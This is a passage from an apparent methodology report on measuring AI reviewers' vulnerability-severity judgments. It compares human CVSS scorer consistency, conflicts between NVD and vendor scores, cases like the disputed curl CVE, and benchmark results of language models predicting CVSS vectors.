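Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. The 68% must therefore be the share of people who changed the band of at least one of their two flaws, not counting changes in a single metric that didn't change the band. If every rating had an independent 43% chance of changing band, 68% of people would change at least one (1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68), so there's no sign that a few careless participants caused most of the changes.

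Scorers gave these four flaws the same rating the second time 57% of the time. In the main survey, two different people agreed on the same flaws 42% of the time. The gap is only about 15 points, which suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency. Memory probably didn't help scorers repeat their ratings much. In *CVSS – Follow-up Survey*, the data release for this second round, only seven of the 31 people asked about a flaw they had scored before were sure that they had seen it.

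Some caution is needed, since the 59 were volunteers and the researchers had picked flaws with inconsistent ratings in the first round.

### What training and experience change

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with a security degree, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. None of them had used version 3 of CVSS before. After an introductory seminar, each participant had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short public descriptions. The study compared their answers with those of FIRST's expert group, leaving out the scope metric, which even the designers of CVSS find hard to rate.

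Security knowledge helped a lot. On the three damage metrics, both the security students and the professionals had less than half the untrained students' odds of error. But the professionals beat the security students clearly only on user interaction. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), gives average errors that amount to plain error rates for the two metrics with only two possible answers:

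| Metric | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack complexity | 47% | 35% | 35% |
| User interaction | 45% | 45% | 28% |

Even the professionals were wrong about attack complexity more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. People who score flaws every day might do better.

The evidence on years of experience is mixed. Among the professionals, Allodi and colleagues found that each additional year cut the odds of error by 14% on user interaction and 20% on privileges required, while knowledge of attack techniques roughly halved the odds on attack vector and complexity. But only 13 professionals supplied the background data for this analysis. Wunder and colleagues studied 196 people and found no effect of years spent using CVSS. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, by about 0.4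 standard deviations. This may be because careful people are more likely to look things up, but consulting the documents is an easy habit to require, and only about a quarter of the participants had it.

### Mistakes and defensible differences

Some disagreements have a right answer. Wunder and colleagues asked all 196 participants how they usually handle seven situations that FIRST's documents settle:

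| Situation | Documented answer | Chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging the damage | Assume the reasonable worst case | 65 (33%) |
| The attack takes advanced knowledge | Assume that the attacker has it | 137 (70%) |
| The attack needs a particular configuration | Assume that the system has it | 92 (47%) |
| The attacker has to trick someone | Reflect it in user interaction | 159 (81%) |
| An ordinary account allows moderate damage, an administrator's serious damage | Rate privileges required as high | 29 (15%) |
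| The damage crosses a security boundary | Rate the component that suffers most | 78 (40%) |
| What "availability" covers | The component's operation, not its data | 74 (38%) |

The average participant gave the documented answer to about three of the seven questions. Many of the other answers are sensible. For instance, 121 people judge damage by a realistic scenario, which is arguably what their employers need, instead of the worst case. But the resulting score isn't a base score, and a tester should count it as an error if the reviewer's instructions call for a base score.

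Other disagreements come from missing facts. Participants in the main survey complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate the three kinds of damage, but only three times that they lacked it for user interaction. For the stored scripting flaw, 46 of 97 rated the loss of confidentiality high and 42 rated it low. Neither rating is a clear mistake on the facts they had, because the description doesn't say what an attacker could read, and only 27 of the 97 said they knew what the software does. Rating both confidentiality and integrity high instead of low raises the score from 5.4 to 8.7.

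Scorers also imagine different attackers. Those who chose "adjacent" for the man-in-the-middle flaw pictured someone on the same Wi-Fi network, whereas FIRST's guidance allows for an attacker anywhere along the connection. The rules are also sometimes hard to apply. In its examples, FIRST rates the Acrobat flaw as "local" but also recommends "network" when a victim could load the file either locally or over a network. A separate guide covers the case where one program downloads the file and another opens it. Given this guidance, it seems harsh to call the 39 people who answered "network" wrong.

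A few scorers decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" arbitrarily to get a low score, because the honest answers gave a score that felt too high.

When two ratings conflict, a tester should first write down the facts each rater assumed. If those facts differ and the finding doesn't show which are right, both ratings may be defensible, and a fuller description of the finding would help more than a better rater. If both raters assumed the same facts and the written rules cover the case, at least one of them has made a mistake. An AI reviewer is probably missing fewer facts than the survey participants were, because it has the code, but code rarely shows how customers deploy the software.

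### Whether version 4.0 helped

No published study seems to have measured whether people score more consistently under CVSS 4.0. The German university FAU, where Wunder works, opened a survey on this question, *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), but its results page, *Consistency of CVSS*, covers only version 3.1. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines how consistently CNAs score identical descriptions, also covers only version 3.1.

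Agreement may improve somewhat under version 4.0. It drops scope, which 39 of the 59 follow-up participants said often causes problems, and its "passive" level of user interaction describes the stored cross-site scripting case almost exactly. But scorers now have to rate damage to other systems separately, which requires facts they often lack.

The security company VulnCheck found that 49% of the CVEs with a version 4.0 score came from a single publisher, VulDB, which consistently answers "none" to the question about damage to other systems. This lowers nearly all of its scores. VulDB may have a good reason, such as not being able to see the other systems, but a reviewer compared with those scores will seem to inflate severity partly because of VulDB's convention.

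### The argument from human disagreement

Even if experts disagree this much, an AI reviewer that disagrees with them could still be worse than they are. It is comparable only if its errors resemble theirs, and whether it rates severity too high or too low matters as much as how often it errs.

In the main survey, 429 ratings matched the published band, 179 were above it and 176 were below. With "none" counted as 0, the mean signed error was −0.004 bands. Participants rated flaws high or critical 401 times, close to the 394 that the published bands would have given, but a third of those 401 ratings were for flaws whose published band was below high.

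The imaginary reviewer B from the previous section, whose errors were all one band too high, had 70% exact agreement, well above the 55% these scorers reached on their harder flaws. But a team that switched from scattered human ratings to B's would have 35% more urgent work. Tests on flaws that already have scores can show whether real AI reviewers also consistently rate severity too high.

Averaging widens the difference. Suppose that several people score a flaw independently and the tester takes the mean. The expected squared error is then

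Squared error = lean² + scatter ÷ number of scorers

Lean is the gap between the average scorer and the reference, and scatter is the variance of individual scorers around that average. Across the eight flaws, the published counts give an average squared lean of 0.105 and an average scatter of 0.593. The expected squared error is therefore 0.70 for one scorer, 0.30 for the average of three, and 0.16 for the average of ten. Adding more scorers can't bring it below 0.105, because averaging reduces scatter but not lean. The middle rating of three randomly chosen scorers would match the published band about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for one scorer.

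The same formula applies to repeated runs of an AI reviewer. Ten runs will smooth out its random variation, but if it rates flaws 0.3 bands too high on average, the mean of the ten runs will be 0.3 bands too high as well. Adding a second model helps only if the two don't share the same lean. Human errors are also spread over many people with different habits, whereas thousands of teams may use the same model and all inherit its mistakes. (A steady lean does have one advantage over scatter, which is that someone who has measured it can subtract it.)

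Human errors are also partly systematic. For the stored scripting flaw, 49 people rated above the published band and only four below. For the man-in-the-middle flaw, ten rated above and 48 below. These biases happened to cancel out across the eight flaws, four medium and four high. The same people rated the medium flaws 0.23 bands too high on average and the high ones 0.24 too low. If the test set had contained only medium flaws, they would have seemed to overrate severity in general.

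Adding people to a panel doesn't correct a bias they share. For the stored scripting flaw, the median rating of three people would match the published band of medium 49% of the time, only slightly more often than one person's rating (45%), and the median rating of all 97 is high. Voting also can't correct a common misreading of the rules. Most participants judge damage by a realistic scenario, so a large panel of them would confidently settle on the wrong convention. Panel members should therefore agree on the written rules and the facts of each flaw before scoring separately.

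To check whether an AI reviewer judges severity at least as well as a person, a tester can have both rate the same findings and compare each one's ratings with those of a panel that excludes that person. The AI reviewer should match the panel at least as often as the person does, and its mean signed error should be no further from zero than the person's.

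## Whether database scores can serve as the answer key

Few teams can pay a panel of experts to rate hundreds of flaws, so most tests of severity judgment take their reference ratings from a public database. But someone at a vendor, government agency or security company chose the answers that determine each published score, often from a short description, and could have made the same mistakes as the survey participants in the previous section.

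### How often the sources conflict

*Who to Trust?*, Baines's analysis for VulnCheck, found that almost 25,000 of the 120,000 CVEs with a version 3 score had scores from both NVD and a CNA. The two scores conflicted for about 14,000 of these, or 56%. The article is undated, but its totals fit early 2023.

Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, compared whole vectors instead of scores. In 2020, NVD and the CNA gave different vectors for 52% of the 2,846 CVEs that both scored. The share was 72% of 13,982 CVEs in 2023, and 66% of about 34,600 from 2015 to 2024.

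These figures overstate the disagreement for a tester who compares only severity bands. Two vectors count as different if even one of their eight answers differs, and many such differences don't change the band. Neither analysis gives the share of CVEs whose bands differ.

Scores can also conflict without either being a mistake, because NVD rates a library wherever it might run, while a vendor rates it inside one product. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, has a score of 10.0 in NVD. The software company Wibu rated it 8.6 in one of its own products, where an attacker first needs a valid client certificate. Similarly, the Linux distributor Suse scored a flaw in the zlib compression library 8.1, against NVD's 9.8, because it judged the attack to be more complex. An AI reviewer that reads one company's codebase has a task closer to the vendor's.

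Other conflicts have a right answer. CVE-2022-36446 is a command injection flaw in Webmin, a web-based tool for administering servers. NVD scored it 9.8, which is critical. But the attacker has to log in first, and Baines calculates that correcting the vector to require high privileges lowers the score to 7.2, which is high. Requiring only an ordinary account would also bring the score below critical, as with the Rocket.Chat flaw. A tester who used NVD's score as the answer key would mark an AI reviewer wrong for rating the flaw below critical because of the login requirement.

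Baines compared how accurately the two sources score user interaction, using two types of flaw that always need a victim's participation: cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. The correct value for user interaction is therefore always "required". The main score in each record, which NVD supplied 97% of the time, had the wrong value in 1.1% of cases. The second score, typically the vendor's, had the wrong value in 15%.

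This mistake always raises the score. For example, it moves a typical cross-site scripting flaw from 6.1 (medium) to 7.2 (high). The check covers only one metric, though, and NVD's error on Webmin was in a different one.

### Similar descriptions with different scores

NVD's scores are also inconsistent with each other. In *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues looked for entries that describe the same kind of flaw but have different scores. They used a language model to turn each description in 124,034 NVD entries into numbers that represent its meaning. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar descriptions of the same type of vulnerability. A separate tool picked out phrases that matter for severity, such as "authenticated user", and the researchers compared only entries whose phrases matched.

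Scores differed within 1,574 of 33,120 groups. Those groups contain 12,866 entries, about 10% of the database and 24% of the entries that could be compared.

The total of 12,866 seems to include every entry in a group whose scores differ, even entries that agree with the majority, so it isn't a count of wrong scores. Any difference qualifies, including one between 6.8 and 7.2 for two Netgear flaws. The method also made mistakes, with 79% accuracy on 1,000 entries that the researchers had sorted by hand. Still, many of the entries were about two points from their group's average, which is enough to change the severity band.

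The results for word-for-word identical descriptions are easier to interpret because they don't depend on a model's measure of similarity. Of 2,234 groups of identical descriptions, 528 (24%) had inconsistent scores. The "privileges required" metric differed most often, in 39% of the inconsistent groups.

Sometimes the error is in the description rather than the score. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup product, have the same description, a sentence about remote code execution, but score 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. When Zhang and colleagues read the original write-ups, they found that the first flaw does allow remote code execution, the second only lets an attacker crash the service, and the third requires local access. All three scores were reasonable, and someone had probably pasted the first description into the other two records. An AI model that saw only the descriptions could not have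 told the three flaws apart, so poor results on such records would not be evidence of poor judgment. A tester should give the reviewer the code, or at least check that the description contains the facts behind the vector.

### Whether the scores run high

Disagreement alone would add noise to a test. It would be a bigger problem if database scores were too high on average, because a reviewer that inflates severity could then pass the test.

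Part of the apparent inflation comes from the move from CVSS version 2 to version 3. Take an SQL injection that gives an attacker full control of an application but not of the machine it runs on. Version 2 measured damage against the whole machine, so scorers would rate all three kinds of damage "partial", which gives 7.5. Version 3 measures damage against the vulnerable component, so all three ratings become "high" and the score is 9.8. NVD also had no critical band under version 2. Both scores follow the rules of their version, but a test set that mixes the two versions will contain a shift in scores unrelated to anyone's judgment.

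A comparison within version 3 is more informative. Miranda and colleagues show how often NVD and the CNAs chose each answer for the 34,557 CVEs that both had scored:

| Answer that raises the score | NVD | CNAs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector: network | 75% | 71% |
| Attack complexity: low | 95% | 83% |
| Privileges required: none | 52% | 46% |
| User interaction: none | 69% | 66% |
| Scope: changed | 21% | 27% |
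| Confidentiality: high | 56% | 43% |
| Integrity: high | 47% | 37% |
| Availability: high | 54% | 39% |

On seven of the eight metrics, NVD chose the more severe answer more often than vendors did. Random error wouldn't produce this pattern, so NVD does rate flaws higher than vendors do. But vendors might be understating the severity of their flaws, so the pattern doesn't establish whose ratings are right.

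The best-known complaint about inflated scores comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. His blog post *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (daniel.haxx.se, 2023) describes a bug in the curl option that sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. curl multiplied this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and an absurdly large number made the result overflow. curl would then retry fairly soon instead of waiting more than 500 million years. Someone reported this as a security flaw in July 2019. Stenberg replied that it was an ordinary bug, and the project released a fix that September.

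Four years later, the curl team learned that an unknown person had obtained a CVE for the bug and that NVD had scored it 9.8. Stenberg objected. As he recounts in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), NVD replied that the record contained very little information and that its policy in such cases is "to represent the worst-case scenario". NVD then proposed new values for five of the eight metrics, which lowered the score to 3.3. A change log in *CVE-2020-19909*, a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, dates the correction to 5 September 2023.

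Stenberg also asked MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE list, to withdraw the record. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow could cause a denial of service by making curl retry too often. curl's own page, *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), lists the vulnerability as "None". Testers could have recorded this bug as critical, low or not a vulnerability, depending on when and where they looked.

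curl has since become a CNA, which gives it control over new CVEs for its software, but not over their scores. The project labels its flaws low, medium, high or critical and doesn't publish CVSS vectors. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, fills in missing scores, and heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* explains that it may do so without consulting the CNA. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg describes how CISA gave 9.1 to CVE-2024-11053, a flaw that the curl team had rated low. He proposed 5.3. Within 90 minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4, without an explanation.

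These cases prove that a published score can be badly wrong, but they don't show that most scores are too high. Maintainers have much more reason to protest when someone overrates a flaw in their software than when someone underrates it, so the public disputes are a biased sample.

### The worst-case defence

Defenders of high scores can point to FIRST's rule that a base score reflects the reasonable worst case. curl has more than twenty billion installations, and a minor bug may well do serious damage in at least one of them. On this view, a high base score for a library is correct even if most users are in little danger, and users should lower the score for their own systems.

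This defence works for some scores, such as NVD's 10.0 for Log4Shell, because the library runs in products where an attacker needs no certificate. It doesn't work for Webmin's score, because the login requirement is part of the flaw, not of one company's setup.

FIRST's reasonable worst-case rule also doesn't cover the original 9.8 for curl. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that "reasonable" doesn't necessarily mean the absolute worst case imaginable, and describes a plausible scenario that fits how people typically deploy and attack the software. FIRST tells scorers to assume an unfavourable deployment, whereas NVD, under its policy for sparse records, assumed unfavourable facts about the flaw itself because it didn't know them. A reviewer that can read the code usually has those facts, and it shouldn't have to reproduce NVD's guess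 to get a good mark.

### Who gains from a high or low score

Each party that influences scores has reasons to push them up or down. NVD told Stenberg that it takes the conservative approach to avoid under-reporting severity. That makes sense for a database, which would be blamed if it gave a low score to a flaw that attackers then used, while false alarms mostly burden maintainers and users.

People who report flaws may gain money or reputation from a high rating. The curl project, for example, used to set its bug bounties by severity level. A developer of the HAProxy load balancer, commenting under Stenberg's first post, joked that CVE stands for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer".

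Vendors have reasons to assign lower scores, since a critical score alarms customers, and some customers' contracts require a fix within a set number of days. Another commenter warned that if only maintainers could file CVEs, vendors would try to hide flaws. But programmers can also have a reason to overstate severity. According to the HAProxy developer, they sometimes have to present a bug as a security issue before their managers will let them add the fix to older versions.

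All this is reason to check each source for bias, and to be suspicious of a test whose reference ratings came from the company selling the reviewer. A tester can't tell from it how large any bias is.

### Which records NVD still scores

NVD's role shrank in April 2026. Until then, NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, aimed to analyse every CVE and add its own severity score even when the CNA had supplied one. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that it could no longer keep up, despite processing nearly 42,000 records in 2025. By mid-November 2026, the year's CVE total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026).

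Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised CVEs that meet certain criteria. One criterion covers critical software, and Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists categories such as network protection, remote access and backup. NIST also still prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have used. It lists other CVEs in NVD as "Lowest Priority" and doesn't plan to analyse them soon. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled".

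NIST also no longer routinely adds a second score if the CNA has provided one. Anyone can email NIST to request a score for a particular CVE, so new records with two scores will tend to be important or disputed ones.

For a tester, this means that NVD scores from different years may come from different sources. A score from 2023 probably came from NVD's analysts, while one from late 2026 is more likely to come from a vendor. If vendors choose milder answers, as they did in the table above, an AI reviewer will seem to inflate severity more on new flaws than on old ones, even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

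The vendors' records also have gaps. In *Navigating the Patchwork* (2025), Thompson, Boshar and colleagues searched for security advisories from 718 organisations and found public ones from 460. Only 64% of those 460 included any severity rating. Of the organisations that used CVSS, 23% mixed versions or didn't clearly state which one they used. The advisories often lacked clear reasons for the chosen answers.

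The next change to the NVD may be automation. In August, NIST asked how it should bring AI into the database's work (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). If language models start to write the NVD's scores, testing an AI reviewer against those scores will compare one model with another.

### What attack records can settle

Since people disagree about severity, it's tempting to ask attackers instead, by checking which flaws they actually use. Three public resources deal with attacks:

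- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the 30-day forecast of attacks described earlier. FIRST updates it daily with a machine-learning model, whose inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and public attack code. It also uses the CVSS metrics, so it isn't an independent check on them.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used.
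- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions: whether attacks or attack code exist, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and the public. The answers lead to "track", "track*" (watch more closely), "attend" (fix sooner than usual) or "act" (fix as soon as possible).

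Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The CVSS scores came from Microsoft. EPSS had scores for only 458 flaws. A security team worked out the SSVC results by hand, once for each possible level of harm to the organisation and the public.

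The systems agreed about as often as they would by chance, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03. When the researchers compared lists of up to 100 top-ranked flaws from each system, only five appeared on all four lists.

The kappas overstate the conflict. To compare CVSS with EPSS, the researchers cut each scale into ten equal ranges and counted how often a flaw fell into the same range on both. But a CVSS score of 8 and an EPSS probability of 80% don't mean the same thing. Most EPSS probabilities are low and most CVSS scores are not, so the two would rarely match even if both systems worked perfectly. The CVSS and EPSS rankings of the flaws were weakly to moderately correlated. The study does show that a tester can't substitute one system for another, since a reviewer that matched CVSS exactly would look almost random when graded against EPSS.

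Attackers use few of the flaws rated critical, but this doesn't show that database scores are inflated, because severity isn't likelihood of attack. Attackers also choose flaws for other reasons, such as how many people run the software and whether working attack code is available. Teams fix critical flaws first, which leaves fewer targets, and KEV lists only attacks that somebody has noticed.

Likewise, a low score isn't necessarily wrong just because attackers exploit the flaw. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) lists flaws under attack, including one in VMware's ESXi that scored 2.7 and one in an Ivanti product that scored 4.3. Those scores may be too low, but attackers can also combine a minor flaw with others to do serious damage. Severity and exploitation are still somewhat related, since Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS tended to give higher scores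 to flaws that later turned out to be exploited.

Attack records are more useful for checking individual answers in a vector. If investigators find that intruders used a flaw without logging in, the answer for Privileges Required should be "None", even if the database lists a different value.

### How a model can inherit the bias

Suppose a database rates 100 flaws the way reviewer B did earlier, with 70 in the correct band and 30 one band too high. One AI reviewer has learned to reproduce the database's ratings exactly, and another rates every flaw correctly.

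| AI reviewer | Exact agreement with database | Mean signed error against database | Exact agreement with correct bands | Mean signed error against correct bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the database | 100% | 0 | 70% | +0.30 |
| Rates every flaw correctly | 70% | −0.30 | 100% | 0 |

Anyone who tests against the database will choose the worse reviewer and conclude that the better one underrates flaws. Testing on records kept out of the training data, the usual protection against a misleading test, doesn't help because those records have the same bias.

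Models seem able to learn a scorer's habits. Miranda and colleagues trained a language model, CVSS-BERT, to predict context-specific scores from vulnerability descriptions. It achieved F1 scores above 90% (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds). They take this as a sign that CNAs follow consistent patterns. But NVD and the CNAs gave different vectors for most of the CVEs in the same study, so a high F1 shows that a model has learned how a source scores but doesn't show that those scores are correct.

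A general-purpose model could pick up the bias without special training, because other websites copy NVD's scores. Stenberg complains that some of them keep the original score long after NVD has corrected it.

### Choosing a reference set

The databases still contain enough usable records for a severity test, which needs only a few hundred. By Miranda and colleagues' figures, NVD and the CNA gave identical vectors for about 11,900 CVEs. Two matching vectors are better evidence than one, at least if NVD's analysts didn't just accept the CNA's answers. The best records to use are those from before April 2026, when NVD still scored routinely.

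However, flaws on which both sources agree are probably easier to rate than average, so a test that uses only those will make the reviewer look better calibrated than it is. The tester should add a random sample of disputed flaws, have at least two people score each one by reading the code and following written rules, and report the results for agreed and disputed flaws separately.

Every record should have a full vector from a single CVSS version. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so it is fair to leave out records without one. Simple checks will catch some of the remaining errors, such as a cross-site scripting flaw scored as needing no user interaction, or an attack described as remote but scored with a local attack vector. Records like CVE-2020-19909, where the maintainers deny that a vulnerability exists, belong in a test of false alarms. Limiting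 how many flaws come from any one CNA also helps, because it keeps one organisation's conventions from dominating the result.

Scores change, so the tester should save a copy of each record with its date and the name of the scorer. Anyone who downloaded the curl records a few days or even hours too early would have an answer key that rates a flaw as critical when it is now rated low.

Finally, the tester can measure the answer key's bias by having a panel rescore about 100 randomly chosen flaws without seeing the published ratings. Mean signed errors on the same flaws can be added. If the database averages 0.2 bands above the panel and the AI reviewer averages 0.1 above the database, the reviewer averages 0.3 above the panel. A reviewer that matched the database perfectly would still rate flaws 0.2 bands too high on average.

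## Testing models on vulnerabilities that already have scores

Testers usually measure AI severity judgment by giving a model the written descriptions of CVEs that have published CVSS vectors, asking it to score the eight CVSS base metrics for each, and comparing its answers with the published ones. This takes little effort because the records supply both the descriptions and the answers, so a test can cover tens of thousands of flaws.

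Such a test measures only how well a model turns known facts about a flaw into a severity rating. Somebody else has already found the flaw, confirmed it and described what it does. An AI reviewer has to do all of that by reading code, and the test can't catch ratings that are wrong because the reviewer misread the code. But the code may also contain facts that a short description omits, such as whether a function checks for a login. The same model could therefore do better or worse on real code.

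### How the answers leak into the test

Public CVE records are probably in the training data of most language models, so a model may remember a score instead of working it out. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, saw this when they added the CVE identifier to the prompt for 1,000 flaws. Accuracy rose a lot because the models used the identifier to recall the published vector. The researchers left identifiers out of their main test, but a model may still recognise a famous flaw from a description that names the product.

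Testing on flaws newer than the model is a better protection. *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (Marchiori, Donadel and Conti, 2025) used the 1,000 newest CVEs in its dataset, all from March 2025 or later. *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of its test on 875 CVEs whose scores came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o's average accuracy per metric was 90.9% on these, compared with 91.5% on the full test set. Accuracy fell about as much for three smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task, so the newer records may just have been slightly harder. Remembered scores don't seem to explain much of GPT-4o's result.

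The examples in the prompt can also leak answers. GPT-4o reached 91.5% when each prompt included the 24 most similar descriptions from a training set, with NVD's answers, but 75.7% at best without examples. Sanvito and colleagues split the CVEs into training and test sets at random, and CVE descriptions are so repetitive that some of the examples were probably near-copies of the test question. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) avoided this by training only on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and testing on those from 2024.

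Even without near-copies, scored examples can teach a model NVD's biases along with its rules. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of the field, argues that high accuracy against published scores mostly shows that a model can learn the structure of the metrics, not that it judges severity better than a human analyst.

### Results on short descriptions

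Jafarikhah and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons of general-purpose models, with six models and more than 31,000 CVEs. The descriptions had a median length of 271 characters, about two sentences. The table compares two of the models with a constant answer, meaning the most common answer for that metric every time:

| Metric | Constant answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
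| Attack vector | 72.7% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 81.9% | 84.7% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 72.9% | 76.7% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 67.0% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 69.5% | 78.1% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Average | 57.4% | 73.7% | 79.0% |

GPT-5 was the best of the six models overall. It scored 84.7% on attack complexity, less than a point above what giving the same answer every time would score, and the other five models fell below that baseline. Its integrity score was lower, at 78.1%, but 41 points above the equivalent baseline.

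These figures also depend on whose scores are treated as correct. Jafarikhah and colleagues used the scores that CNAs put in the CVE records, 84% of which rate attack complexity as low. Sanvito and colleagues used NVD's scores, and their GPT-4o set-up got 96.5% on attack complexity. In the comparison by Miranda and colleagues, CNAs chose "low" 83% of the time and NVD 95%. Much of the gap between 81.9% and 96.5% could therefore come from the choice of reference scores.

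Marchiori and colleagues tested seven small and mid-sized models without giving them examples. Six got the attack vector right at least 91% of the time, but none exceeded 48% on privileges required or 47% on availability. Six of the seven scored between 46% and 48% on privileges required, as one would expect if they mostly gave the same answer. A conventional classifier reached 73% and 77% on these two metrics, but it had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of published answers for other CVEs, again with a random split.

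Different models also tend to misjudge the same vulnerabilities. In the test by Jafarikhah and colleagues, all six models got availability wrong for 28.7% of the CVEs. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been wrong on about 0.4%. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so the other five models were all wrong too on nearly nine in ten of the CVEs it missed. (The paper also reports that all six missed attack complexity for 17.9% of CVEs, which doesn't fit its own table, since GPT-5 missed only 15.3%.) A classifier trained to combine the six models' answers beat GPT-5 by only one point on average. Agreement from a second model is therefore weak evidence that the first model's rating is right.

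The shared mistakes could come from descriptions that lack necessary facts, from wrong answers in the database, or from tendencies the models share. Jafarikhah and colleagues mostly blame the descriptions. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o gave this reason when asked to explain certain mistakes, but a model's account of its own errors isn't very reliable. They also found no strong correlation between the length of a description and the models' accuracy.

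Dixit and colleagues did find a relationship between description length and accuracy. Their best model gave the right severity band for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions, 74.4% of the third quarter and 73.9% of the longest. A correlation coefficient can understate a pattern that rises and then levels off, so missing facts probably explain some of the errors.

### From eight answers to one band

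A severity band depends on all eight answers, so a model with 80% or 90% accuracy on each metric can still get most vectors wrong. If it gets each answer right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole vector right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Multiplying GPT-5's eight accuracies in the table gives 15%. Its true figure should be higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same hard cases, but it can't exceed 68%, GPT-5's accuracy on its worst metric.

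Two studies give enough figures to follow the loss from answers to bands:

| System | Average per metric | All eight right | Right band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| Word-count classifier | 86.5% | 42.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with 24 examples | 91.5% | Not reported | 77.3% |

The first two rows are from Dixit and colleagues, who fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model on scored CVEs and compared it with a classifier that weighs only words and word pairs. The third is from Sanvito and colleagues. GPT-4o got more than nine in ten answers right but still put almost a quarter of the flaws in the wrong severity band.

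A wrong vector can still lead to the right band. On the full 2024 test set of 36,325 CVEs, the fine-tuned model got 51% of the vectors wrong, but about two in five of those still led to the right band.

One wrong answer is often enough to change a flaw's severity rating. NVD scored CVE-2024-0003 at 7.2 because the attacker needs high privileges. The description mentions an "administrative service" but also a "malicious user", and the fine-tuned model answered that no privileges were needed. Its other seven answers were right, but this error raised the score to 9.8. Among vectors with exactly one error, 38% had the error in privileges required, which can easily move a flaw between high and critical.

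The fine-tuned model's scores were also 0.33 points too high on average. It rated 7,568 flaws critical, compared with NVD's 4,800, and fewer than half of its critical ratings matched NVD's.

The word-count classifier's results suggest a simple reason for this. When Dixit and colleagues trained it to predict the severity band directly, it rated about 4,700 flaws critical, almost the right number. When they trained it to predict the eight answers and computed the band from those, it rated 7,755 critical. It picks the most likely answer for each metric separately, and by Miranda and colleagues' figures, NVD's most common answer appears to be the severe one for every metric except scope. Together, those answers give a score of 9.8. A scorer can therefore rate far too many flaws critical even if its guess for each metric is sensible. The same may happen when a language model fills in a vector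 from a vague description.

### When the vector, score and label disagree

Dixit and colleagues also tested Phi-3.5-mini before fine-tuning, without giving it examples ("zero-shot"). For each of 2,000 CVEs, the model had to write the eight answers, a score and a severity label. Its written score equalled the score computed from its eight answers in only 3.4% of cases, and its label matched the written score's band in 37.0%.

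The result depends on which output the tester grades. The labels were right for 20.8% of the flaws, while bands computed from the vectors were right for 43.5%. Both did worse than answering "medium" every time, which would have scored 47.5%. The model labelled 62.4% of the flaws critical and only nine of the 2,000 medium.

It isn't clear which of the three outputs best represents the model's judgment. The vectors gave better severity bands than the labels, but the written scores were closer to NVD's than the scores computed from the vectors, with an average error of 1.58 points instead of 2.08. Replacing a written score with a computed one makes the output consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

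This was a small model, with 3.8 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning 99.8% of its scores matched their vectors. In a small trial by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 with access to a Python interpreter computed every score correctly. Still, a tester should save the vector, score and label separately and count how often they disagree. If a reviewer's label doesn't follow from its vector, a team that checks the vector learns little about the label that will block its build.

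### Full bug reports

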